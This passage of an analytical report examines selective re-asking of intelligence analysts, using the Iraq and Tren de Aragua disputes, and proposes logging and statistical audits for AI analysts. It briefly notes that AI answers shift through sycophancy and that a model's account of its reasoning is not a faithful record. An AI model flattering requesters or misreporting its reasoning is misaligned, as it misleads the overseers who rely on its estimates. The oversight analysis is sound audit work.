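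Pillar expects that without this climate the weapons estimate would have had different wording, emphasis and caveats, though he doesn't claim that it would have reached a different conclusion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* objects that his own evidence implicates the agencies, since their managers let welcome drafts through. That is a fair point about who gave way, but it doesn't explain why the managers preferred those drafts. Pillar infers that they wanted to avoid putting unwelcome papers on a policymaker's desk.

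Jessica Mathews, president of the Carnegie Endowment, was more willing to infer a motive. She argued (2004) that officials' demands for raw intelligence and the separate intelligence cell in the Pentagon were hard to explain except as pressure. She may have been right, but her argument depends on inferring intent from conduct, and the senators had seen much of the same conduct and disagreed about it.

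### Tren de Aragua, 2025

The National Intelligence Council writes assessments that combine the views of the American intelligence agencies. Soon after Donald Trump returned to office, his adviser Stephen Miller wanted the council to assess whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, then an acting senior director at the National Security Council, passed on the request. She dates it to January 2025 and says its wording almost matched the condition for using the Alien Enemies Act. That 1798 law lets the government remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. The match doesn't prove bad faith, since an official who wants to use a law needs to know whether its condition holds.

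The council answered on 26 February that the government was not directing the gang, though the FBI partly dissented. On 15 March Trump invoked the act anyway and proclaimed that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's regime. Five days later the *New York Times* revealed the council's answer.

Savage, Barnes and Haberman describe what happened next, drawing on emails that circulated inside the agencies. On 24 March Joe Kent, chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, wrote to Michael Collins, the council's acting head. Kent attached the newspaper article, said it was necessary to "rethink" the assessment, and asked for a new one by the end of the week that would reflect "basic common sense". On 3 April he wrote that it needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. He wanted it to say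 that the gang's leaders had sanctuary in Venezuela, and to say more about the Biden administration's border policy. Collins agreed to some of the edits.

The council finished the new memorandum on 7 April and still judged that the Maduro regime "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The full text of the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025) is more mixed. It reports that low-level Venezuelan officials possibly helped the gang's leaders escape from a prison in 2023. The council also judged that the gang's small cells and loose structure make it highly unlikely to be smuggling migrants in large numbers.

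Kent was reportedly happy with the memorandum and ordered it declassified, which led to its release on 5 May. On 13 May Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

The administration said the two officials themselves had politicized intelligence. According to Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025), Gabbard's office cited whistleblower complaints that Collins was "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda, and her deputy chief of staff pointed to the leak of a classified council document. The office told AP that the two had opposed Trump, but gave no examples. It told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that the published timeline of the emails was "false and fabricated". Kent's defenders said he wanted to show more of what the agencies knew about the gang.

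Curlee believes Collins lost his post because he held firm. The timing of the dismissals is consistent with that, but it doesn't rule out the administration's explanation, and outsiders haven't seen the complaints, so they can't check them. Her account also leaves out that Collins accepted some edits and that Kent liked the result. The council kept its main conclusion, but Kent got changes to the text around it.

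Emily Harding, in CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, gives an innocent reading of Kent's request alongside the obvious one. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had been interviewing detained migrants, and he may have wanted the council to take new interviews into account. But the FBI had already written in a January 2025 memo that the regime was enabling the gang, according to Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S*, and Harding notes that the other agencies knew of the interviews and did not believe them. In the published parts of his emails, Kent appeals to common sense and to how opponents might use the document, but doesn't mention new interviews.

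### Good reasons to ask again

Harding considers it normal and healthy for a policymaker to ask analysts to revisit an old judgment, as long as the request comes without pressure for a particular outcome. She counts mocking an analyst for missing the "obvious" as pressure.

New evidence is the clearest reason to ask again. If new interviews had prompted Kent's request, he could have sent them to the council and asked whether they changed its estimate. The analysts could have answered no and explained why.

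An unclear answer also justifies a second question. The April memorandum said that Maduro's leadership "probably sometimes tolerates" the gang's presence, a phrase Harding calls extraordinary because it is so uncertain and claims so little. A reader could reasonably ask how often "sometimes" is and who tolerates the gang. In the Iraq case, the Senate committee complained that analysts had not explained their uncertainties to policymakers, so more questions of this kind would have been useful.

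Someone may also ask again to test an assumption. Kerr and colleagues found that the agencies had focused their intelligence collection on the details of Iraq's weapons programmes and had not set out to learn whether the programmes were still running. An official could have asked what the evidence would look like if Iraq had stopped. This differs from repeating "Does Iraq have weapons?" because it specifies which assumption the analysts should set aside.

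In a devil's advocate exercise, someone deliberately argues against the prevailing view. The repeated searches for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda could have served this purpose. The exercise produces the best available argument for one side, which is useful as long as nobody presents it as the agency's own estimate.

Finally, the decision that an assessment informs may change. Curlee points out that much came to depend on the judgment about Venezuela when American forces struck alleged drug boats and then seized Maduro in January 2026. Someone planning a military operation has good reason to reopen an assessment that officials first requested for a deportation policy, because a mistake would do far more harm.

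All five reasons would apply just as well if the first answer had been welcome. An official who reopens a judgment because of new evidence should do so whether the evidence helps or hurts the policy. The requester can also write the reason down before seeing the next answer. Someone who only wants a more favorable answer can still invent a reason, but they have to claim something specific that a reviewer can check, such as a new report or an ambiguous word.

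### Marks of selective re-asking

Selective re-asking has four observable marks. Neither case shows all of them clearly.

| Mark | Iraq and al-Qaeda | Tren de Aragua | Could a reviewer see it in a log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester repeats the question when the answer is unwelcome, but not when it is welcome | Probably, if Roberts was right about where the questions fell | Consistent, but one question can't establish a habit | Partly. The reviewer also has to know which answer was welcome |
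| The requester supplies nothing new | Mixed | Apparently | Yes, if the log includes the documents sent with each request |
| The asking stops at the welcome answer | No welcome answer came | Unclear | Partly. The log shows when the asking stopped but not why |
| The requester uses one answer and doesn't mention the others | Officials used raw reports and passed over the analysts' judgment | The proclamation contradicted an answer the public hadn't seen | Only by comparing the log with what the requester wrote |

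The direction of the answer matters in both cases, but each has another possible explanation. After the September 2001 attacks, an official could honestly think that missing a real link to al-Qaeda would be far worse than wasting analysts' time. That official would question every "no" and accept most "yes" answers. The resulting work would still be biased, as the example of the 100 questions shows, so a reviewer can object to the pattern without accusing the official of dishonesty.

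In the Venezuelan case, Kent wrote almost four weeks after the council delivered its unwelcome answer. By then the president had made a public claim and a newspaper had revealed that the agencies disagreed with it. This fits Rovner's argument that leaders press for agreement when they need intelligence to defend a policy in public. A log of requests would have contained only an answer in February and a repeated question in March, so the reviewer would have needed the newspaper to understand the gap.

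The log is most useful for checking whether the requester supplied anything new. In the Iraq case, the requests that sent analysts back to old reports came with nothing new, but the Pentagon staff who brought evidence to the August meeting did supply something, whatever its quality. In the Venezuelan case, Kent sent a newspaper article about the assessment he wanted changed. An empty attachment field doesn't prove that a request was improper, because an official can test an assumption with old evidence, but the reviewer can then ask which assumption the official was testing.

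The point at which someone stops asking is weaker evidence, because questions often stop when a deadline arrives. Kent apparently stopped once he was happy with the memorandum, which could suggest that he was seeking a particular answer. But the memorandum still contradicted the president, so either Kent had only wanted more context, as his defenders said, or he misjudged what he had been given. In the Iraq case, officials could not stop at the answer they wanted about al-Qaeda because analysts never gave it.

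Leaving out the other answers harms readers most. Pillar says that Secretary of State Colin Powell's presentation to the United Nations in February 2003 never claimed an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda but was meant to suggest one. Officials and sympathetic writers could create that impression from raw reports because they did not have to present the analysts' negative judgment alongside them. With an AI analyst, a pattern audit could find this kind of omission by comparing the office's briefing paper with the log.

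### How far the human cases apply to AI

Repeated questions wear analysts down and keep them searching the same reports instead of doing other work. Pillar counts this diversion of effort among the ways that questions politicize intelligence. Analysts also learn from the repetition which answer their superiors want, though they can learn this without being asked repeatedly. After the dismissals in 2025, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that unless there was evidence to justify them, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on supporting the president's agenda.

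An AI analyst's answers vary because of chance, wording and sycophancy, not fatigue or fear, so part of Rockefeller's complaint no longer applies. But Roberts's defence is also weaker. When officials sent human analysts back to the files, the analysts did more work and might have found something they had missed. An AI analyst given the same request and documents mostly repeats its earlier work. Asking again improves the result only if the new run adds something, such as a document, a clearer question or a different assumption.

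The human analysts in both cases also kept their main conclusion. According to the press report *Ex-CIA Official Faults Use of Data on Iraq*, Pillar wrote that officials rarely ask an analyst directly to reshape a result, and almost always fail when they do. They may fail partly because analysts have to stand by what they wrote before. If Collins had reversed his council's February judgment in April, colleagues would have asked him what had changed. An AI analyst that starts each session afresh doesn't have to explain a reversal, so these two cases give little reassurance that it would withstand repeated requests. The cases may not even be typical of human analysts, because those who gave in quietly would have left less for journalists and senators to find. Curlee took two decades to write about the graph that a general deleted from her laptop.

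Fear can still affect the work through the people who operate the AI. An analyst who has read about Collins might rerun a question until the system produced an answer that seemed safe, even though no official had asked for it. The runs could show all four marks, but the log would list the analyst as the requester and would not include the officials whose reaction the analyst feared.

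## What must be logged, and which requests count as the same question?

The journalists and senators who investigated the Iraq and Venezuelan disputes had to use interviews and emails to piece together who asked what. An AI analyst runs on a server that can keep a much better record by logging every request as it arrives. No agency appears to have published a log kept for a pattern audit, so the evidence on logging consists of directives, records rules and proposals, most of which deal with answers that somebody used.

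### What each entry should contain

Each run needs its own log entry. The server should create the entry when the request arrives, because a requester who dislikes the answer's opening sentence can stop the run and start again.

| Field | What a reviewer can't see without it |
|---|---|
| Requester, office, and the person who wanted the answer | Whether one office asked five times or five offices asked once each |
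| Time | The order of the answers, and whether the asking stopped at the one the office used |
| Full wording, with earlier messages in the same conversation | Hints, objections and changes of definition |
| Attached documents | Whether anything new justified the request |
| System instructions | A slant in the standing text that precedes every request |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update or a higher temperature moved the answer |
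| Full answer | Which way the estimate moved, and what caveats came with it |
| Use in a product or briefing | Which answer the office chose |

The log needs a separate field for the person who wanted the answer, because an analyst may rerun a question after a phone call from a policy office. The field doesn't help when the analyst is only guessing what the office would like.

System instructions are text an operator puts in front of every request, often where the requester can't see it. If an office could add a line there telling the model to assume the foreign government is lying, the answers in the gang example would lean one way even if every request were neutral. Short instructions can matter a lot, as they did when Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select results that fit the hypothesis.

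The hardest thing to record is whether and where an answer is used. The server can log copying and exporting, but it can't detect an official reading "likely, about 60%" and typing it into a paper. It is more reliable to number every run and require papers to cite the number of any run they use. A reviewer can then start from the paper and find the run, along with any others on the same question.

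### Discarded runs and the run count

If an agency keeps a perfect entry for every answer that reaches a briefing but deletes the others, nobody can tell how many times an office asked the question. In the earlier calculation, an office that asked the gang question five times got a highest answer of 29% on average, while an office that asked only once would get 29% or more about one time in eight. If both reported 29%, their entries would be identical.

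The agency also has to decide what counts as a run. Pressing a "regenerate" button should count, and so should a run that the requester stopped halfway, since either one shows the requester at least part of another answer. A fixed batch should count only once. If the agency submits every question 20 times and reports the average, the requester has had one chance at a welcome answer, though the log should keep all 20 answers. An AI agent may also send dozens of smaller requests while working on one question. The agency should log those under the run that started them, because counting them separately would make ordinary research look like repeated attempts at the same question.

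### Which requests belong together

A workable test is to count two requests as different questions if their correct answers could differ, for example if the answer to one could be "yes" while the answer to the other is "no".

In the gang example, Wednesday's request fails this test. The office asked whether "elements of the government" direct the gang. If one ministry did so on its own, the answer would be "yes", but the answer to Monday's question would still be "no". Whenever the government directs the gang, some element of it does too, so the probability for Wednesday's question can't be lower than for Monday's, and the answers of 20% on Monday and 40% on Wednesday could both be right.

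The other four requests belong together. Tuesday's added two reports but asked about the same fact, and the log would show the reports as the reason for asking again. On Thursday and Friday the office changed the form of the answer it wanted. The grouping rule determines what the reader of the briefing paper learns. (The 12 extra requests in the last row are also invented.)

| Grouping rule | Resulting groups | Note printed beside Friday's 60% |
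|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | Five groups of one | First run |
| Same fact | Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday together; Wednesday alone | Fourth run, earlier answers 20% to 45% |
| Same subject | All five, with 12 requests from other offices about the gang's leaders and money | Seventeenth run |

Grouping requests too narrowly hides the pattern, and anyone can escape the group by changing a word. If the groups are too broad, a careful office looks as though it asked the same question 17 times, and readers would soon learn to ignore such numbers, including the ones that should worry them. Adding only Wednesday's request is a smaller mistake, but it still misleads readers because its 40% makes the climb from 25% to 45% look gradual when part of it came from an easier question.

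Wednesday's run still matters to a reviewer. If the office had used that answer and written "the government" in its paper, it would have swapped one question for another, and a strict grouping would have hidden the swap. The note could therefore read "fourth run, plus one on a related question".

There are three practical ways to group requests by question. The easiest is a declared number, which the requester receives when opening a question and enters again with each later run. Before showing the next answer, the form can also ask why the requester is repeating the question. But five colleagues who ask the same question without knowing about each other will open five numbers, and the method relies on the people under review to report their own repetition.

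Human coders can read for meaning. Two people should sort the same requests separately and compare results, because one judgment can affect many pairs of requests. Five requests make ten pairs, and coders who disagree only about Wednesday's request will disagree on four of them. The labour also grows quickly, since n requests make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a thousand requests make 499,500.

Software can compare that many. A common method turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program scores each pair of texts by the cosine of the angle between their lists, where 1 means the lists point the same way, and groups the pairs that score above a threshold. Embeddings tend to capture subject matter better than small qualifying words. Suppose Wednesday's request, which is a different question, scores 0.95 against Monday's,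 and the repeats on Tuesday, Thursday and Friday score 0.93, 0.84 and 0.78. A threshold of 0.90 includes Wednesday's request and excludes Thursday's and Friday's, while a threshold of 0.75 includes all four. No threshold gives the right group, because the different question scores higher than every repeat.

Linking each request to its nearest neighbour can also put different questions in the same group. "Directs the gang" is close to "cooperates with the gang", which is close to "tolerates the gang", so a program could group all three. The National Intelligence Council's April 2025 memorandum on Venezuela gave a different answer for each verb. A reviewer of that group would see answers move from "no" to "probably" when only the verb had changed.

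A sensible arrangement would use declared numbers, have software search for likely matches across offices, and have human reviewers decide the doubtful pairs. The reviewers should settle the groups before they see the answers or the requesters' names. Otherwise they could try different groupings until one showed a suspicious rise, which would be a form of p-hacking.

### What American rules and proposals cover

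Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2025), is the main directive on AI in the American intelligence agencies. It requires each agency to make its AI auditable and to audit it periodically. Agencies must also keep data traceable from inputs to outputs as far as practicable and, with some exceptions for security, tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive. Those duties would support a pattern audit. But the required audits cover the AI's performance and compliance with guidance, and the directive does not explicitly require agencies to keep every prompt or discarded answer.

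ICS 206-01, a separate standard from December 2024, governs how analysts cite public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that it covers generative AI, and Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer, told the outlet that it applies to all-source analysis as well as open-source reports. According to Pangea Research, analysts must describe an AI tool, including the model version, the prompt and any system-level instructions, in enough detail for readers to judge its contribution. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a software vendor's blog post by Mason, includes an example citation that quotes the whole prompt, a request for a formal report on the city of Beijing.

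A citation like that would have improved the gang paper by showing readers that the office asked for a plain verdict. It would still have left out Monday's 20%, because analysts cite only the sources they used. The older standards for analysis have the same gap. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) notes that they don't explicitly address technology, though the duty to describe "methodologies" is broad enough to cover AI use. The standards also require analysts to explain changes in their judgments. An agency could extend that duty to an AI analyst's earlier answers, but only if it had kept them.

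Two proposals from the summer of 2026 go further. In June a research note in the CIA's journal recommended that analysts separate human contributions from AI ones and describe the prompts used. It also called for audit logs and after-action reviews to examine cases where AI-derived judgments led to mistakes. A review that starts from a known mistake will miss selective re-asking that happened to produce a correct answer, and it may come years after the decision.

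In July The Cipher Brief published a plan by practitioners who build intelligence systems. They would preserve each analyst's judgment unrevised and score it against events. This rule would also work well for discarded runs, because nobody could later change an early estimate of 20%. However, the plan's log holds analysts' judgments and their sources. Customers would query the latest judgment through a chat system, and their queries would help set the analysts' priorities, but the practitioners don't propose reviewing those queries for repetition. They also warn that a model's account of its own reasoning isn't a faithful record of why it reached a conclusion. A reviewer therefore can't make up for a missing run by asking the AI analyst why its estimate changed.

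General records law can easily let agencies delete the runs that matter most. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which went to federal records officers on 21 August, bases the record status of AI material largely on how it is used. A prompt that someone saves in an agency system and circulates is likely to be a federal record. Query results that the agency never acts on are likely not records, and the agency can delete them without an approved schedule. In the gang example, Friday's answer would probably be a record, but the earlier ones probably would not.

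Even where the earlier answers qualify, the agency may not have to keep them long. The National Archives lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records, those used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. They can destroy "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days, once they no longer need them. In August 2002, Pentagon staff met with the CIA's analysts and challenged them about al-Qaeda. If an agency had kept runs from that month for 180 days, it would have deleted them before the invasion of Iraq, and the Senate committee reported 23 months after the meeting. According to Pangea Research, ICS 206-01 requires analysts to preserve fast-changing sources that shaped a product for at least a year, but that minimum would also have expired before the committee reported.

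Under the memo, an agency may record everything its employees do in an AI system, and the record becomes a federal one if the agency captures it and uses it for official business. A standing pattern audit would probably meet that condition. But in the memo's example, a security department pulls the log of an employee it already suspects. A pattern audit needs logs of everyone's runs before anyone is under suspicion. It also needs logging that requesters can't turn off, but according to the memo, some products let users disable it.

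Australia's rule more explicitly allows agencies to keep prompts. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* tells agencies to weigh the risk when deciding which outputs to keep, along with their prompts, inputs and sources. An agency could therefore keep every run on a question of war but few of the runs that tidy up a memo.

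White House offices come under the Presidential Records Act, which makes presidential records public property and requires staff to preserve them. In April, the Justice Department advised that President Trump need not comply (The Standing, *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional*, 2026). On 20 May, a federal judge called the act "likely constitutional" and ordered most staff in the Executive Office of the President to follow it. Between the opinion and the ruling, the White House counsel told staff to keep material related to their duties (Sneed, *White House tells court it's preserving presidential records*, 2026). Staff could discard routine text messages, but not those containing unique information unavailable elsewhere. The counsel was writing about texts, but the same test would require staff to keep AI answers, since a discarded answer would be unavailable elsewhere.

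Whether the White House keeps such answers is now in dispute. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* describes a letter of 28 October 2026 in which Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia told Trump that official AI prompts and outputs are presidential records and asked what controls exist for logging them. They were responding to a report in *TIME* that Trump had asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The White House says it preserves all the records the law requires, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026). An official who was present recalled Grok answering that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. A log could show how Trump worded the question and how often he asked it, which a recollection of one answer can't establish.

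### Who holds the logs

With an ordinary commercial chatbot, requests go to the vendor's servers, and the vendor may keep them. The National Archives notes that an agency hasn't necessarily "received" material on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude unless the agency downloads or otherwise captures it for official purposes. Freedom of information law is similar. National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* explains that an agency is more likely to legally control AI logs if it sets the retention rules and can export the conversations. It generally has no duty under that law to fetch records that only the provider holds. Classification would keep most intelligence logs from the public anyway, but an agency that wants a pattern audit still needs a contract that lets it export every run.

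A classified network changes who can see the requests. The agency, or a cloud contractor with security clearances, can run a copy of the model on its own machines, and the copy can answer requests without sending them to the company that developed it. If the network has no outside connection, the developer sees no requests unless the agency passes them on or gives the developer's staff access. The cloud contractor may run the machines that store the log, but encryption and access rules can limit what its staff read. ODNI's directive requires AI to run on systems approved for the classification of its data, but it doesn't specify who must hold the log or whether a vendor may read it, so those terms depend on each contract.

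A log of full answers would be highly classified, which would limit who can review it. Under the directive, if a model might reveal secret material it has handled, its output normally takes the highest classification of everything it has handled.

### Summaries that hide individual users

An agency could avoid some of these risks by keeping summaries instead of full logs. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, produces such summaries. A model extracts the topic of each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a general description of each group. Clio drops groups with too few users. Staff can then study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations.

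Clio's summaries would help an agency learn that questions about Venezuelan gangs had doubled in a month, but they would be nearly useless for finding selective re-asking. The office in the gang example made only five requests, which would be excluded by a minimum group size meant to protect individuals. If the requests were part of a larger group, the summary would omit their order, their differences in wording and their link to the briefing paper. Clio also groups requests by broad similarity, which suits a study of topics but would put Monday's question and Wednesday's in the same group.

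Using pseudonyms loses much less information. The agency could replace each name with a fixed code and have someone other than the reviewer hold the key. The reviewer could still count the runs, put the answers in order and compare them with the paper. The protection is only partial, because in a small office the wording or timing of a request may reveal who sent it. But runs are counted per question, regardless of who asked, so a reviewer can correct the gang paper without the key.

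## Can a reviewer tell selective re-asking from chance?

Even with a complete log sorted into question groups, a reviewer still has to decide whether an office's pattern of repeats is selective or due to chance. Honest offices also repeat questions, and some will happen to do so mostly after unwelcome answers. Statistics can show how unusual a pattern would be for an honest office, but the result depends heavily on what the reviewer assumes honest offices do. The calculations use imaginary offices and requesters, and the real data come from a bank and from hospitals.

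### A log of 30 answers

An office asks an AI analyst 14 questions, then asks some of them again to get 16 more answers, for a total of 30. Suppose for now that the reviewer knows which answers the office wanted.

| Answer | Office asked again | Office stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Welcome | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The office asked again after 75% of the unwelcome answers and 10% of the welcome ones. The reviewer can weigh this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed behaviour under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Calculating it requires a rough model of each kind of requester. Suppose neutral requesters ask again 30% of the time whatever the answer, while selective ones ask again 80% of the time after an unwelcome answer and 10% after a welcome one.

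| What the requester does | If selective | If neutral | Ratio | Times in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again after an unwelcome answer | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 15 |
| Stops after an unwelcome answer | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 5 |
| Asks again after a welcome answer | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 1 |
| Stops after a welcome answer | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 9 |

One re-ask after an unwelcome answer gives only 2.7 to 1 in favour of "selective". But if the office made each decision independently, the ratios multiply, and the whole log gives

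(8/3)^15 × (2/7)^5 × (1/3) × (9/7)^9 ≈ 15,000.

A selective office would be about 15,000 times as likely as a neutral one to produce this log. To calculate the probability that the office is selective, the reviewer also needs a prior, which is the probability before seeing the log. If 1% of offices are selective, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 150 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

A short log is much less informative. In the gang example, the office asked again after three unwelcome answers (not counting Wednesday's, which was to a different question) and stopped after the welcome one on Friday. The likelihood ratio is about 24, so with a 1% prior, the probability that the office was selective is only about 20%.

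Assuming independence also exaggerates the evidence. A tense week or an anxious supervisor can cause several re-asks at once. If the decisions in the long log came in pairs that always went the same way, the reviewer would have half as much evidence, and the ratio would fall from 15,000 to its square root, about 120.

### Honest surprise

The neutral requester in this model is unrealistic because people tend to question answers that surprise them, and officials who believe in a policy will be surprised by answers that undermine it. Suppose honest requesters ask again half the time after an unwelcome answer, and still 30% of the time after a welcome one. The likelihood ratio for the same log then falls from 15,000 to about 38, and with a 1% prior, the probability that the office is selective is about 28%.

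| How often honest requesters ask again after an unwelcome answer | Likelihood ratio for the log | Probability that the office is selective, from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15,000 | 99% |
| 40% | 430 | 81% |
| 50% | 38 | 28% |
| 60% | 7.5 | 7% |
| 75% | 2.8 | 3% |

The same log can support a near-certain conclusion or almost none, depending on this rate, so a reviewer shouldn't guess it. An agency could estimate it by averaging across the logs of all its offices. Selective offices will hardly affect the average if they are only 1% of the total, but if they are a large share, the average will make selective re-asking look normal and the reviewer will miss most of the offices that do it.

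The surprise and preference explanations differ in one prediction: someone who asks again out of surprise should also do so after surprising good news. Requesters could write down roughly what answer they expect on the form for each new question. The reviewer could then check whether the office also questioned welcome answers that were far from the expected ones. There may be few such answers, because officials often expect what they hope for.

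### A bank that kept every attempt

The closest real parallel comes from consumer lending. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 loan applications at a large European bank. A loan officer typed in the customer's details, and a computer returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The computer refused any application rated worse than a cut-off. The officer couldn't overrule a refusal but could change the details and try again. Officers' bonuses depended on the loans they made, not on whether customers repaid them.

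The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. One little-used risk system kept all 442,255 attempts, but the officers generally didn't know this. Officers made 48% more attempts when the first one failed than when it passed, or roughly 30% more after the researchers allowed for differences between customers, loans and officers. A careful officer might also recheck the figures after a refusal, so this gap doesn't show bad faith.

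Better evidence came from a rule change in January 2009, when the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11. A rating of 12, which had been good enough, now meant refusal, and applications that started with a 12 received 0.83 more attempts on average. The same rating had become unwelcome. An intelligence reviewer could look for a similar change when a government commits to a new policy. If an office starts re-asking after the kind of answer it used to accept, ordinary surprise is a less convincing explanation.

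Berg and colleagues then used later defaults to separate corrections from manipulation. If officers were fixing honest mistakes, loans with many attempts should have been no riskier than other loans with the same final rating. Before the change, 12.15% of the loans that just met the cut-off after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those that met it in one or two. Two notches above the cut-off, the difference was under half a percentage point. Loans that were retried quickly also defaulted more often. The first rating helped to predict default, but the change from the first rating to the last did not.

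A reviewer could do the same for an AI analyst by scoring both the first answer and the one the office used against what happened. If re-asking corrects mistakes, the answers that offices use should turn out more accurate than the first ones. This would be the most convincing evidence a reviewer could get, but it would come slowly. The bank had results for almost 117,000 loans, while an office with 14 questions may wait years to learn the truth about half of them. An agency would have to pool questions from many offices, and it would learn more about re-asking in general than about any one office.

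Sometimes a reviewer can tell from the order of the attempts. One loan officer cut a customer's recorded debts from €23,000 to €10,000, which lifted the application over the cut-off. The officer then entered €19,000, saw the application fail again, and went back to €10,000. The researchers concluded that the last figure was clearly not a correction. A reviewer of an AI log might likewise find a requester who adds a caveat to the question, sees the probability drop, and removes the caveat.

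The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), also concludes that officers with volume-based pay significantly manipulated ratings. The bank's cut-off made the pattern unusually easy to see because everyone knew which answer was unwelcome, but few intelligence questions have a similar cut-off.

### Where the used answer ranks

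A different test ignores why the office asked again and looks at which answer it used. If an office made five runs on a question and chose among them for reasons unrelated to their direction, the used answer would be the most favourable one time in five. Suppose a second office asked eight questions five times each, and in six of the eight it used the most favourable answer. The chance of six or more is

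28 × 0.2^6 × 0.8^2 + 8 × 0.2^7 × 0.8 + 0.2^8 ≈ 0.12%.

This test doesn't require an estimate of how often honest people re-ask, but it does require several questions, because using the highest of five answers to a single question could easily happen by chance. In the gang example, Friday's answer was the highest of the four to the same question, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

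Ties weaken the test a lot. AI analysts that round to the nearest 5%, or answer only "likely" or "unlikely", will often give the same answer twice. If two of the five runs tied for the top answer on every question, an office choosing a run at random would use a top answer 40% of the time. It would then have about a 5% chance of using a top answer on six or more of the eight questions.

The innocent explanation is that later prompts are better. An office that clarifies its question and adds documents has good reason to use the last answer. If the improvements also pushed the estimate steadily in one direction, the last answer would be the most extreme even without any selection. The chance calculation is valid only if the five runs are interchangeable, and they aren't if the fifth prompt was better than the first.

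The reviewer can check this in two ways. Better prompts should sometimes move an answer against the policy, so the reviewer can check whether the office still used its last answer when that happened. The reviewer can also give the first and last prompts to analysts who don't know which one the office used or what answer either produced, and ask which is the better question. The office has a good defence if they prefer the last prompt in most cases, but not if they see no difference or think the first prompt was more neutral.

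Even a very small probability doesn't show how much the choice mattered. An office that always picks the top answer may gain 2 percentage points or, as in the gang example, 40. The psychologist Jelte Wicherts made a similar point in a 2012 mailing list thread, *The Greg Francis critiques*, about a test for missing studies. He said that the test can show that a problem exists but not how badly it has distorted the result. A reviewer should therefore also report the size of the shift.

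### Too many successes

The test Wicherts was discussing comes from medicine. In *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) compared the number of studies in a body of research that reached statistical significance with the number expected to. They estimated the expected number by adding up each study's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of an assumed size. A clear excess suggests unpublished failures, selective analysis or fraud, but doesn't show which. They found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large meta-analyses, but called the test exploratory and thought it worked best across many meta-analyses at once.

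With an AI analyst, a reviewer can measure the expected rate by resubmitting the office's first wording of each question 20 times. Suppose a welcome answer comes up a third of the time. In the log of 30 answers, the office stopped at a welcome answer on nine of its 14 questions. If the office used the last answer it got to each question, about 4.7 would be welcome by chance, and the probability of nine or more would be about 1.7%.

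Honest surprise also changes this result. An office that re-asks half the time after an unwelcome answer and 30% of the time after a welcome one will stop at a welcome answer about 41% of the time, because it replaces unwelcome answers more often. Such an office would stop at a welcome answer nine or more times out of 14 with a probability of about 7%.

The psychologist Gregory Francis applied the method to individual psychology articles, with a cut-off of 10%, and started a long argument. Morey (2015), in *Statistical alchemy and the "test for excess significance"*, objects that nobody can say how many successes to expect without knowing why the researchers stopped. Suppose a laboratory runs studies until one fails and then publishes them all, including the failure. If it publishes five studies, exactly four are successes. If each study had a 40% chance of success, a laboratory that planned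 exactly five would get four or more successes only 9% of the time. Because 9% is below the cut-off, the test would flag the first laboratory even though it had hidden nothing.

Francis replied under the post that his test estimates how often an exact repetition of the reported studies would do as well, so the original stopping rule doesn't matter. That wouldn't help an intelligence reviewer, who wants to know how the set of answers came about. But a full log removes much of Morey's difficulty because it records every decision to stop, which readers of a scientific article can't see. The likelihood ratio uses those decisions as evidence.

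### When few requesters are selective

When few requesters re-ask selectively, a test that is usually right about individuals can still flag mostly honest people. Suppose an agency has 2,000 requesters, 1% of whom are selective, and its test detects 80% of the selective requesters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 16 selective requesters and 99 honest ones.

| | Requesters | Flagged |
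|---|---|---|
| Selective | 20 | 16 |
| Honest | 1,980 | 99 |
| All | 2,000 | 115 |

Only 16 of the 115 flags (14%) are correct. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of P values* (Colquhoun, 2014) uses this comparison to show that scientists who claim a discovery whenever a result passes the 5% threshold will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

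The agency can reduce false alarms by testing the 115 flagged requesters again on new questions. It will then flag about 13 selective requesters and 5 honest ones, so about 72% of the remaining flags will be right. This assumes that false alarms are random among honest requesters, but an honest official who covers a volatile country and has to ask again every time the news changes may be flagged in both rounds.

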